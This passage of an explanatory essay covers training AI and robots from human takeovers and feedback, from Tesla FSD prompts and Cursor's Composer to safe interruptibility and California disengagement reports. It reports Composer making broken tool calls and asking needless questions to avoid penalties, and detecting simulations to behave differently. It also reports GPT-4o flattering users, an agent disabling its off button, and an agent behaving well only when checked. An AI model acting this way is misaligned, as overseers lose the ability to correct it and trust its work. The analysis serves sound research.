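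Asking drivers for their reasons could separate these cases. In late April 2026, Tesla began requiring an answer after each takeover, according to Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on 'Full Self-Driving'*. The prompt used to disappear after a few seconds, but now it stayed on the screen until the driver chose a reason or recorded a voice message. Tesla North's *Tesla Refines FSD Intervention Screen with Slicker, Less Obtrusive Design* (2026) gives the question as "Why did you intervene?" and the options as Navigation, Preference, Discomfort and Critical.

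Tesla's release notes, reproduced in TeslaMagz's *V14.3.2 (2026.2.9.8)* (2026), confirm part of this. In them, Tesla asks drivers to help improve the system by "selecting an intervention reason on the main screen after taking over." The notes do not list the options, state that an answer is compulsory, or explain how Tesla uses the answers in training.

The answers are also unreliable. Electrek reports that some drivers tap any option to clear the screen, and that pressing the microphone button twice sends an empty voice message and removes the prompt. Careless answers distort the rarest category most. Suppose 50 of 1,000 takeovers are critical, a quarter of drivers choose among the four options at random, and the rest answer correctly. About 100 takeovers will be labeled "Critical", but only about 41 of those will be critical.

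With the next version, in May 2026, Tesla began displaying the distance driven without an intervention and the driver's longest intervention-free streak, according to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.6* (2026). Drivers may also let a small error pass to preserve a long streak. The log would then show fewer takeovers and more driving that people appeared to approve of, although the car drove no better.

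### Why corrections become scarce and unrepresentative

As a system improves, each hour of supervision produces fewer corrections. If the robot in the 100-error example goes through a second round of retraining with the same effects, takeovers at errors fall to 5.4 per month. The developer would then need almost 11 months to collect as many of these takeovers as in the first month. Missed errors fall to 29.4 per month, only 30% below the original number.

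Takeovers when the robot has made no error may not become rarer as it improves. Suppose people also take over 20 times a month for comfort or preference, regardless of how well the robot works.

| | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 48 | 34.8 |
| Takeovers at errors | 58 | 14.4 | 5.4 |
| Missed errors | 42 | 33.6 | 29.4 |
| Takeovers without an error | 20 | 20 | 20 |
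| Share of takeovers without an error | 26% | 58% | 79% |

After two rounds, people make almost four-fifths of the new takeovers for comfort or preference, not to correct an error. IWR gives human steps half the total weight, so these takeovers would supply about 39% of the training signal if all takeovers last equally long and the developer trains only on the latest month's data. Keeping older corrections dilutes this effect, but many of those concern errors that the robot no longer makes.

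Late takeovers leave another gap in the data. In simulation, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, 2026) found that late takeovers are less effective than prompt ones at showing how to avoid an error, because they begin after the error has happened.

With driver-assistance systems, selection begins before a takeover is possible, because drivers choose when to switch the system on. In *Article 39*, a dashboard of safety evidence for European regulators, Tesla acknowledges that traffic, weather, lighting and the difficulty of the road may influence that choice. If drivers turn the system off before a snowstorm, the log contains no errors in snow and no corrections for them. Tesla partly addresses this in its safety evaluation by testing the system on fixed routes in six European cities. Similar routes could provide training data for conditions that customers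 avoid, but only if the planners think to include those conditions.

### Modelling when people step in

One remedy is to build a model of the decision to take over, so that a policy can learn from moments with and without a takeover. Korkmaz and Bıyık, in *MILE*, assume that a person compares what they would do with what they expect the robot to do. The probability of a takeover in situation s is

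P(takeover | s) = E_a[ Φ( Q(s, a) − E_a′[Q(s, a′)] − c ) ]

The action a is one the person might take, and a′ is one they expect from the robot. E is an average over those actions, Q is the value of an action, and c is the effort of stepping in. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the result into the probability that the person steps in. If the person's action is worth 2 more than the robot's expected action and c is 1, that probability is Φ(1), or 84%. If the two actions are equally good, it is Φ(−1), or 16%. If more awkward controls raise c to 3, the probability in the first case also falls to 16%.

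The robot does not know Q. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people choose better actions more often, in such a way that

Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) = ln π_human(a | s) − ln π_human(a′ | s)

This lets them replace the unknown values with the probabilities that a policy gives to each action. They train one network as the policy and another to represent what the person expects the robot to do. They train both to predict when takeovers occur, and also train the policy to reproduce the person's corrections. A step without a takeover therefore affects the policy, even though it contains no human action to copy.

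In four simulated tasks, MILE did as well as or better than HG-DAgger, IWR, Sirius and RLIF with the same number of interventions. But the simulated supervisor used MILE's own formula to decide when to step in, which gave MILE an advantage it would not have with real people. The test on a real robot arm is more informative because a person supervised it. The robot had to push an eight-sided block through a matching hole, with three attempts per round. After four rounds, or 12 attempts, MILE succeeded 80% of the time, while the other imitation methods improved little.

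In a study with ten participants, MILE also predicted takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds or a rule that always predicted no takeover. But it uses only the current situation, and Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people may watch for a while before acting. The Q-OIL study supports this concern with a model that predicts a takeover when progress over recent steps is too low. On new data, the model identified 60.6% of the moments when people intervened, but only 17.5% of its predicted takeovers were correct. Random guesses at the right frequency were correct 8.4% of the time, so the model does better than chance but leaves most of the timing unexplained.

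MILE also needs a supervisor who is paying attention. Bıyık's *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* treats the absence of a takeover as implicit positive feedback if the person is present and able to step in. A supervisor can meet that condition and still miss a subtle error, and the lack of a takeover then counts as approval.

Adding the chance that the person is paying attention does not solve the problem by itself. If a person is attentive 50% of the time, and steps in 80% of the time when attentive, takeovers occur 40% of the time. The log would look the same if a fully attentive person were less concerned about the error and stepped in 40% of the time. An independent measure of attention would help. Tesla's cabin camera, for example, monitors whether drivers are attentive, but a driver can look at the road and still not notice that the car has misread a sign.

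### Reviewing random stretches without takeovers

A more direct remedy is for reviewers to check a random sample of recordings in which nobody stepped in and mark any mistakes. They can replay a recording and see what happened next, so they may notice errors that a supervisor missed.

The main difficulty in finding missed errors is the amount of video someone has to review. Suppose the robot's first month consists of 10,000 one-minute recordings with at most one error in each. Nobody took over in 9,942 of them, and 42 of those contain a missed error. Someone who reviews a random 500 of the 9,942 and recognises every error will find about two on average, and has roughly a 12% chance of finding none. Finding 20 would require reviewing about 4,700 recordings, or 79 hours of video.

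Software can reduce the work by flagging suspicious recordings, such as those with sudden braking, for more frequent review. The developer must still include some unflagged recordings, or the review will find only the errors that the software recognises. The developer must also note each recording's chance of selection to correct for the uneven sampling. Such a sample can also help estimate the detection rate, which is discussed in a later section.

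Reviewers can catch only the errors they recognise from what the sensors recorded. They may also share the supervisors' blind spots, especially if the company trained both groups in the same way. Once a reviewer finds an error, someone still has to provide a better action, either by labelling the recording with the right movement, which is difficult without controlling the robot, or by recreating the situation and demonstrating it.

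### Weighting by the probability of intervention

If people catch some kinds of error less often than others, a developer can weight each correction by 1/p, where p is the probability that someone steps in when that kind of error occurs. In the 100-error example, each of the 54 obvious corrections gets a weight of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and each of the four subtle ones gets 1/0.1, or 10. The weights then add up to 60 for obvious errors and 40 for subtle ones, which match the true number of each.

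This works only on average. If people have a 10% chance of catching each of the 40 subtle errors, the number they catch typically varies by about two from month to month, so the estimate of 40 varies by about 19. Four corrections also carry 40% of the weight, so one clumsy takeover among them could strongly affect the policy.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* sets out two conditions under which selected data can give exact estimates. One is that selection is unrelated to the true label among cases with the same recorded information. Drivers break this condition if they take over because they hear a siren that the car does not record. According to *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), ignoring such unrecorded factors leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations.

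The other condition, called strict overlap, requires every kind of case to have a chance of selection that is not close to zero. If people never notice a certain error, the log contains no corrections of it to weight. A model then has to extrapolate from other cases, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the result may be wrong.

The developer also has to know p, the share of errors that people catch, and cannot calculate it from a log of takeovers alone. If the log has four takeovers for one kind of error, people may have caught 10% of 40 errors or all four that occurred. The correct weight is 10 in the first case and 1 in the second, and the developer can find out which applies only by searching for errors that people missed.

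## How the signal can be gamed

Missed errors would distort the training data even if the machine had no influence over which errors people miss. Training on people's reactions also changes how the machine behaves in front of them. If an action avoids a bad score without improving the work, training makes that action more common. This is called reward hacking, where the policy raises the measured reward without doing what its designers meant to reward. Operators and users can also distort the signal, because they have their own targets and preferences.

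### Training on users' reactions

Cursor is a coding tool whose Composer model edits programmers' files and runs commands for them. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and has since renamed the tool Grok Build, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. Before the sale, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how Cursor trained Composer on users' responses. Their reason was that a programmer's computer is easy to simulate but the programmer is not. The procedure has four steps:

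1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version of Composer. One cycle draws on billions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.
2. Cursor converts those responses into rewards and adjusts the model's weights.
3. The new version goes through a set of tests, including CursorBench, which consists of tasks from the company's own engineering work.
4. If nothing has become significantly worse, Cursor releases the new version to users.

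Users typically respond within an hour of a suggested edit, and the whole cycle takes about five hours, so almost all the data come from the version being trained. Data from older versions would increase the risk of reinforcing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor gave different users different versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues do not give the starting rates or the number of users. If the 2.28% is a relative change and, for example, 80% of edits stayed before, about 82% stayed afterwards. They also don't list which user responses make up the reward. If surviving edits are among them, the test shows that training increased what it rewarded, which is weaker evidence that the code got better.

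### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer reads files and runs commands by calling tools. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts could never receive a negative reward.

Training made discarded examples more common even though they earn no reward, probably because a model's options compete for probability. Suppose that on one kind of hard task, 98% of Composer's calls are valid and 2% are broken. Most of the valid attempts fail, so each round of training halves the odds of a valid call relative to a broken one. After five rounds, the odds fall from 98:2 to about 3:2, and the model breaks about 40% of its calls. On easy tasks, valid calls stay common because they often succeed.

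Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. Developers must also decide whether to train on attempts that exceed a length limit. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) cites one team that discarded such attempts and found that the model's outputs lengthened too quickly. In small trials, Cursor saw no benefit from discarding them, and it kept them in the training data.

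The other exploit involved questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. To see the incentive, suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad edit earns −1 and a question earns 0. If an edit has probability p of being good, its expected reward is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

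This is negative whenever p is below 50%, so asking has a higher expected reward on every difficult task, even if the user's request was clear. Jackson and colleagues say that nothing in the reward reversed this incentive, and that the rate of editing would have fallen steeply without a correction. They noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate, but did not publish the new formula.

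One possible fix is to subtract a small penalty c from the reward for each question. Editing then has a higher expected reward than asking when 2p − 1 > −c, or p > (1 − c)/2. With c at 0.2, the model would edit whenever it had more than a 40% chance of success. If the penalty is too large, the model will guess at ambiguous requests when it should ask.

### Errors that users do not notice

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users creates more opportunities for reward hacking but makes it harder to sustain. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want their work done and are "less forgiving", so each attempted exploit becomes a bug report that Cursor can use to repair the training system.

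A model can game simulated training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which the company deleted features from existing software and rewarded the model for rebuilding them. In one case, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a programming interface. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell when an environment is simulated and behaves differently when it does. Training on real sessions removes that difference.

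However, both of the exploits described earlier arose with real users. Users could see that Composer was asking questions instead of editing, but the reward did not penalise this. Cursor found the problem by monitoring how often the model edited, and later found the tricks in simulation with monitoring tools. In both cases, it had to look at something other than the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that a higher reward means a better model, provided that the reward captures what users want.

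Hidden errors break that condition. An edit can stop a program from crashing by ignoring the fault that caused the crash. The user sees a working program and keeps the edit, and Composer gets its reward long before anyone discovers that the program has been losing data. Suppose two versions of a model each make 1,000 edits, and users undo every error they notice:

| | Older version | Newer version |
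|---|---|---|
| Errors that users notice | 100 | 60 |
| Errors that users do not notice | 20 | 60 |
| Edits that stay in the code | 900 | 940 |
| Correct edits | 880 | 880 |

The newer version's edits remain in place 4.4% more often, but its code is no more likely to be correct. Cursor's 2.28% increase could reflect better code, errors that are harder to notice, or both. CursorBench is a partly independent check, but only for the faults it tests for.

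Cursor expects Composer to take on longer tasks, with users returning every few hours to judge a complete result. Jackson and colleagues think this feedback will be rarer but clearer. That seems right for failures that show up in the result, but longer tasks also leave the user with more code to check.

### When users prefer the worse model

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT, because it was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

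Users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it, and OpenAI's automated tests looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway because of users' reactions. After two days of wider use, OpenAI concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. It began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after completing the release.

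Wider use therefore did expose the fault, as Cursor's argument predicts, but the ratings and A/B tests had been favorable. OpenAI changed several things at once, so the case does not isolate the effect of the ratings, and OpenAI called its own explanation an early assessment. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky. Whether a user keeps an edit is probably a better signal than a thumbs-up, because code that doesn't run will frustrate programmers even if the model flatters them. But both signals reward the model according to what the user believes about its work.

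### Why being stopped can bias learning

Human interventions can also distort learning even when the reward is correct. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and whenever the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner wanted it to fetch boxes and only meant to keep it dry.

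A learning system may also find a way to prevent people from interrupting it. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) describes a simulation in which a person could stop an agent with a button during training. By trial and error, the agent learned to take a detour to disable the button and then return to the square where it earned rewards.

Orseau and Armstrong call a learning method safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it ends up choosing actions as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. Whether a method has this property depends on how it estimates the value of an action. Two standard methods move the estimate towards these targets:

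Q-learning: r + γ · max_a Q(s′, a)

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward, γ the discount factor, s′ the next situation, and a′ the action taken next. Q-learning uses the value of the best available action, even if a person then imposes a different one, while Sarsa uses the value of the imposed action. In the warehouse, ignoring discounting, Q-learning gives going outside a value of 1, because the best action there is to carry a box. Sarsa gives it a value of 0.5, because half the time the next action is a shutdown, so only the Sarsa agent learns to stay indoors.

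The modified version, Safe Sarsa, changes one term by drawing a′ from the robot's own policy, whether or not the robot gets to carry out that action. As the policy improves, the estimate approaches 1, as it does in Q-learning.

The protection depends on how the system records an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong treat a shutdown as an action that the robot itself takes under an imposed policy. If the log instead showed that the robot chose to carry a box and received nothing, Q-learning would also learn that carrying boxes earns only 0.5. Deleting the interrupted episodes is also likely to bias learning, and Composer's broken tool calls are an example of how discarding data can go wrong.

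The proofs also require a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and a learner that tries every action in every situation infinitely often. Interruptions must therefore be partly random, at least early on, or the robot might never learn what happens in places where people always stop it. The proofs assume that interruptions depend only on the current situation, whereas Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people respond to progress that has stalled over several steps. Orseau and Armstrong say, however, that most of their results hold without this assumption. A robot that learns from camera images with a neural network meets few of the other conditions. HIL-SERL uses the policy's own next action in its updates, much as Safe Sarsa does, but the guarantee does not extend to it.

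#### Methods that ignore oversight and methods that evade it

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the theory to any case where something changes an action before the learner carries it out. Langlois and Everitt tested four methods on a small task whose reward has a flaw. The learner can work in a simulation without oversight or in reality. Doing the task properly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 more in either place. Before the real task starts, a supervisor simulates the learner's policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in that simulation, the supervisor aborts the real task, with a penalty of 3.

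| Method | Where it chooses to work | In the simulation | In reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it and is stopped |
| Sarsa using the policy's own next action | Reality | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it and is stopped |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits the flaw | Would exploit it |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Does the task properly | Exploits the flaw |

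Each method behaved the same way in all 100 training runs. An evolution strategy, which tries variations of a whole policy and favours those with the highest total reward, found the highest-reward solution, which was to behave well in the supervisor's simulation and exploit the flaw in the real environment. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and the modified Sarsa arguably preferable, even though they get less reward, because their attempts make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

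Whether a method ignores interruptions depends on the quantity it is designed to estimate or maximise. Researchers had suspected that it depends on whether the method is "off-policy", meaning that it can learn about one policy while following another. But the modified Sarsa also ignores interruptions, even though it is on-policy.

A learner that ignores interventions may also ignore harmful changes to its own actions. In another test, the learner could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. The two methods that left their off switch alone drank the whisky, while the other two avoided it but disabled the switch. A robot that ignores all changes to its actions also fails to learn to avoid damaging its own motors.

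### Penalising takeovers on purpose

Safe interruptibility stops a robot from learning to avoid interruptions. RLIF instead penalises the step before each takeover, so the robot's only aim is to avoid takeovers. A takeover may be the best available evidence of what the person wants, unless the reward already captures the task, in which case the robot need not learn anything about its goal from the takeover.

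Fewer takeovers mean better behaviour when people step in for the right reasons. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* shows mathematically that several intervention rules move a policy closer to the expert's. Under each rule, the expert steps in when the policy does something the expert would not do. Its experiments used simulated experts and emergency stops, so they don't show how closely real supervisors follow such rules.

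The size of the penalty also matters. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) trained a simulated car under a supervisor who could take the wheel. Their method, HACO, has no task reward. It learns to value the person's actions above the car's actions that the person overrode, and subtracts a penalty for causing a takeover. Without that penalty, the car learned to provoke takeovers, for example by driving off the road when near the edge. The method estimated the value of the car and the person driving together, so a mistake that brought in a better driver could look worthwhile. With a flat penalty of 1 per takeover, the car learned not to move.

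Li and colleagues trace the trouble with the flat cost to late reactions. By the time a person hits the brakes, the car may already be braking, and the penalty then falls on a correct action. They use this cost instead, where a_n is the car's action and a_h the person's:

C = 1 − (a_n · a_h) / (‖a_n‖ ‖a_h‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two actions. If the car accelerates while the person brakes, the cosine is −1 and the cost is 2. If both brake, the cosine is 1 and the cost is 0. The formula compares only the direction of the actions, so the cost is also 0 if the car brakes gently when it needs an emergency stop. The cost applies only at the first step of a takeover.

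*HAIM-DRL* (2024) applies the same penalty and warns that a policy trained with unlimited takeovers may depend on them and fail when it drives alone. *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (2021) adds a fixed penalty to an ordinary task reward, and that reward can encourage the car to keep moving. It assumes that people step in only when the car behaves badly, but some Tesla drivers take over because they enjoy driving.

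All of these penalties treat an error that nobody saw the same as no error. Suppose a robot can pack glasses on top of the packing paper or underneath it. On top, it chips 5% of them, and the operator notices and steps in every time. Underneath, it chips 20%, but the operator notices only one in ten of the chipped glasses. Expected takeovers per glass are 0.05 on top and 0.02 underneath, so a policy that minimises takeovers will pack the glasses underneath and chip four times as many.

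That robot is hypothetical. The failures Li and colleagues observed, in which a car left the road or did not move, were easy to see. The closest demonstration of hidden misbehaviour is the evolution strategy in Langlois and Everitt's experiment, which used only a toy task.

### Operators with targets

An operator's employer may also measure the wrong thing. Companies disclose little about how they judge remote staff, and the risks in this table are inferred from incentives, not drawn from documented cases.

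| What the employer rewards | What an operator might do | Effect on the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per hour | Approve plans without checking them | Bad plans carry a human's approval |
| Few takeovers | Wait, or let small errors pass | Errors look like acceptable behaviour |
| Short takeovers | Hand back control too early | Recoveries are incomplete |
| Many corrections collected | Step in when the robot needs no help | Good behaviour looks like a mistake |

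Suppose a robotaxi sends 1,000 proposed plans to remote staff, and 50 of them are wrong. Careful operators reject 40 of the 50, so 10 of the 960 approved plans are wrong, or about 1%. Hurried operators reject only 20, so 30 of the 980 approved plans are wrong, or about 3%. If the company trained on approved plans, as Motional says it could, the hurried operators would give it about three times the share of bad examples. Its dashboard would still look better, because it would show faster answers and half as many rejections.

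Speed matters when a car is blocking traffic, so dropping the speed target would not fully solve the problem. An employer could also check a random sample of answers and judge operators on their accuracy. A target for few takeovers does less harm if operators are also held responsible for the errors they let through. Companies can lower the count themselves, including by choosing easier routes or defining takeovers more narrowly, which the next section covers.

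Tired operators can leave a similar record without trying to game the signal. Li and colleagues warn that frequent requests can exhaust a supervisor, who then responds late or incorrectly. An employer who mistakes this fatigue for carelessness might set stricter targets, when shorter shifts would help more.

### Users who correct strategically

Some users are known to give false answers. Electrek reports that some Tesla drivers tap any option to clear the prompt, though they probably don't care how the answer affects training. Drivers could also plausibly tolerate small errors to protect an intervention-free streak, but this is not documented.

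Users of a coding assistant could try to influence the model. A programmer might complain about adequate work, hoping for more effort next time. A company that sells a software library could tell its staff to keep every edit that uses the library and undo every edit that uses a competitor's. If the signal comes from a million users, 50 employees would have almost no effect. But Jackson and colleagues say Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for individual organisations. If 200 people use such a version, the same 50 would supply about a quarter of its training signal.

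## What disengagement statistics count and leave out

For more than a decade, the best-known public figures on human takeovers came from California, where the Department of Motor Vehicles required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report their disengagements every year. Claims Journal (2020) called the reports a selective snapshot, but also the only standardized measure of the technology available to the American public. In April 2026, the state replaced the reports with other measures.

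### What testers had to report

From 2014, each company with a California testing permit had to report how many miles its cars had driven in autonomous mode, and the place, conditions and cause of each disengagement. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reproduces the legal definition of a disengagement. With a test driver in the car, a deactivation of autonomous mode counted if the technology had failed, or if safe operation required the driver to take immediate control. Without a test driver, a deactivation counted if the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required it.

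Much driving was exempt from California's reporting requirement. Companies did not have to report tests on private roads, in other states or in simulation, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). Driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) were exempt because they rank below Level 3 on the industry's automation scale, so the person legally remains the driver. Commercial services were also exempt, because companies did not have to report disengagements that occurred under a deployment permit.

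That last exemption came to cover most of the driving. Waymo's cars drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly. In the last full reporting year, December 2024 to November 2025, all companies together drove just over 9 million test miles, 4.192 million of them with no driver in the car. The California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) reported 4,498,066 test miles for the year before, 552,895 of them driverless. The driverless share rose from 12% to almost half in one year.

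### Three companies that cannot be ranked

The campaign group Consumer Watchdog compiled the latest figures for three companies in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

The three mileages total 4.7 million miles. That is close to the statewide mileage without driverless testing, so the table probably covers only cars with a safety driver.

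The DMV says, with good reason, that the reports are not designed for comparing companies. Ranking companies by these figures would make Zoox three times as good as Waymo and 94 times as good as Nuro. The Robot Report points out that each company decides for itself what counts as a disengagement, and Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (2019) calls the result a "messy statistic" because different teams report different things. The cars also do different work. If a company removes the safety driver where its cars perform best, its tests with a driver take place on the harder roads, and its rate in those tests may get worse as its technology improves.

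Nuro's own trend is hard to interpret for the same reason. Its average fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025, while it was preparing to supply a robotaxi service in San Francisco. The software may have got worse, the routes harder, or the drivers more cautious.

Consumer Watchdog wrote in a headline that Nuro "could not go 700 miles" without human intervention, but 646 miles is the average distance between disengagements. If disengagements occur at random at a constant rate, the chance of driving 700 miles without one is e^(−700/646), or about 34%, so some of Nuro's cars probably did go that far.

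### How the figures can change when the driving does not

#### Easier routes

Suppose a car disengages once every 1,000 miles in the city and once every 20,000 miles on the motorway. The company tests it for 100,000 miles.

| Share of miles in the city | City disengagements | Motorway disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 1 | 1,235 |
| 20% | 20 | 4 | 4,167 |

Moving the tests to the motorway more than triples the average without any change to the software. A company could do this to impress investors or because it wants to build a motorway truck, and the published figure would be the same in either case.

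Waymo may be an example of the opposite shift. *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) reports that Waymo averaged 29,945 miles per disengagement in 2020. In 2021, as its San Francisco fleet grew, Waymo reported 292 disengagements at a rate of 0.126 per 1,000 miles, according to an article on the website techyes. That is about one every 7,900 miles. Waymo's software is unlikely to have become almost four times worse in a year, and busier streets are a more plausible explanation.

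Permit rules can also reward easy routes. California's new rules require a minimum number of test miles before a company can advance to the next permit. SFCTA objected in *San Francisco County Transportation Authority Feedback on Proposed Regulations* (2025) that under the draft, a company could meet the mileage requirement by naming the whole state as its operating area and driving from one end to the other and back 30 times. SFCTA did not accuse any company of doing this.

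#### Narrower definitions

Apple's tests of self-driving cars in California show how much the definition of a disengagement matters. Apple first reported almost every disengagement, which came to about one per mile. In mid-2018, it began counting only those it considered "important", meaning that they might have led to a safety problem or a traffic violation. Its average then rose to about 2,000 miles between reported disengagements. Apple disclosed the change, but a chart of the two figures alone would make the new definition look like an improvement in the cars.

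Companies can also narrow the count less visibly by using simulation. A company can replay a takeover in a simulator and, if the simulated car avoids a crash, conclude that safety did not require the driver to step in. Suppose drivers take over 100 times in 100,000 miles and the simulator predicts a crash in five of those cases. The company could report one disengagement per 20,000 miles instead of one per 1,000. That may be an honest reading of the old definition, but the figure is only as reliable as the simulator.

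#### Distance without help and number of helps

Some companies report the share of distance that a machine covers alone, as Woowa does for its delivery robots. This measure can reverse the ranking given by a count of takeovers. Suppose two cars each travel 10,000 miles. People take over the first car 100 times, for a tenth of a mile each time. They take over the second once, after a sensor fails, and drive it 100 miles home. The first car has 100 times as many takeovers but covers 99.9% of its distance alone, compared with 99% for the second.

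| | First car | Second car |
|---|---|---|
| Distance without help | 99.9% | 99% |
| Miles per takeover | 100 | 10,000 |

The first car has the better share of distance but needs a person 100 times as often. A company that wants to remove the driver should care more about the second row.

#### Small counts

Zoox's average is based on 20 disengagements. If disengagements occur at random, the 95% confidence interval for its true average is 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement. Waymo's 174 disengagements give a narrower interval of about 17,000 to 22,000 miles. The intervals do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap, but differences in routes or definitions could.

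A count of zero also leaves room for a bad rate. If the true rate is λ events per mile, the probability of seeing none in n miles is e^(−λn). This falls to 5% when λn is about 3, so the highest rate compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is

λ ≈ 3 / n

If "notable" has a fixed meaning, Tesla's 380,000 robotaxi miles without a "notable" incident are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as one incident per 127,000 miles.

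California's new minimum for cars is 50,000 test miles per stage. A company that completes them without a crash has shown only that its cars crash less than once every 16,700 miles or so, a distance the typical American driver covers in 15 months. SFCTA notes that traffic on the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge covers more than 50,000 miles in a single morning rush, and that 100 test cars driving 25 miles a day each would need only 20 days. It asked for at least a million miles. Even a million miles would provide almost no evidence about deaths, which occur about 1.2 times per 100 million miles on American roads. Showing that test cars match that rate would take about 250 million miles without a death.

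### Do disengagements predict crashes?

A disengagement rate would still be useful if companies with worse rates went on to have more crashes, but there is little public evidence that they do. In *Autonomous Vehicles*, Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016) studied the early California reports and found that accidents correlated strongly with autonomous miles driven. More driving gives any car more chances to crash, so this result does not show that a high disengagement rate predicts a high crash rate. A proper test would compare both rates per mile, on similar roads, across enough companies to rule out chance.

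Even a good test of whether disengagements predict crashes might find no relationship, or a negative one, because a takeover can prevent a crash. A company whose drivers step in at the first sign of trouble will report many disengagements and few crashes.

Many crashes also involve no takeover. The California State Assembly cites a study that found 58% of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. If an autonomous car brakes abruptly for a shadow and the car behind hits it, the safety driver may have no time to intervene.

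In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign less than 2.5 seconds after a rounding error shut down its driving system. An annual total would count this disengagement, which led directly to a crash, the same as a harmless one. Crowe reported that Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, averaged 28,520 miles per disengagement in 2020, within 5% of Waymo's figure. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another driver had knocked her into its path, and the company never regained its permit to operate without a driver. The similar rates in 2020 did not predict how differently the two companies would fare, though one pair of companies is too small a sample to show whether disengagement rates predict outcomes in general.

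### Why California changed the rules

In April 2025, the California DMV proposed replacing annual disengagement reports with monthly ones. It wrote in its *Initial Statement of Reasons* that the reports could alert it to challenges the cars met on the road. The proposal would have required companies to report takeovers even if a simulation later showed them to be unnecessary. The definition in the *Express Terms* would also have included any deactivation made when the test driver "determines it to be appropriate."

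By December, the department had abandoned disengagement reports, and the rules that took effect on April 28, 2026 do not include them. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and that stakeholders had advocated a different measure. These stakeholders were largely the companies, which the department describes as collectively opposed to expanding the reports. By contrast, San Francisco's SFCTA wanted the state to set standards for disengagement rates, and a letter from the city's transport agency asked that the reports remain public and include locations (SFMTA, 2025).

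The department's account of the old reporting duty is also hard to reconcile with the law. The department says companies had to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions," but the old definition covered only failures and takeovers needed for safety. The description fits the department's abandoned proposal much better than the rule that was in force.

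On a charitable reading, the department may be describing the reports it received. Nobody can say exactly when safety "requires" a takeover, so a careful company might have reported every precaution. But in that case, a vague definition caused part of the trouble, and a clearer one would have been another remedy. The department could have asked companies to label each takeover as a failure, a danger or a precaution, and then counted them separately.

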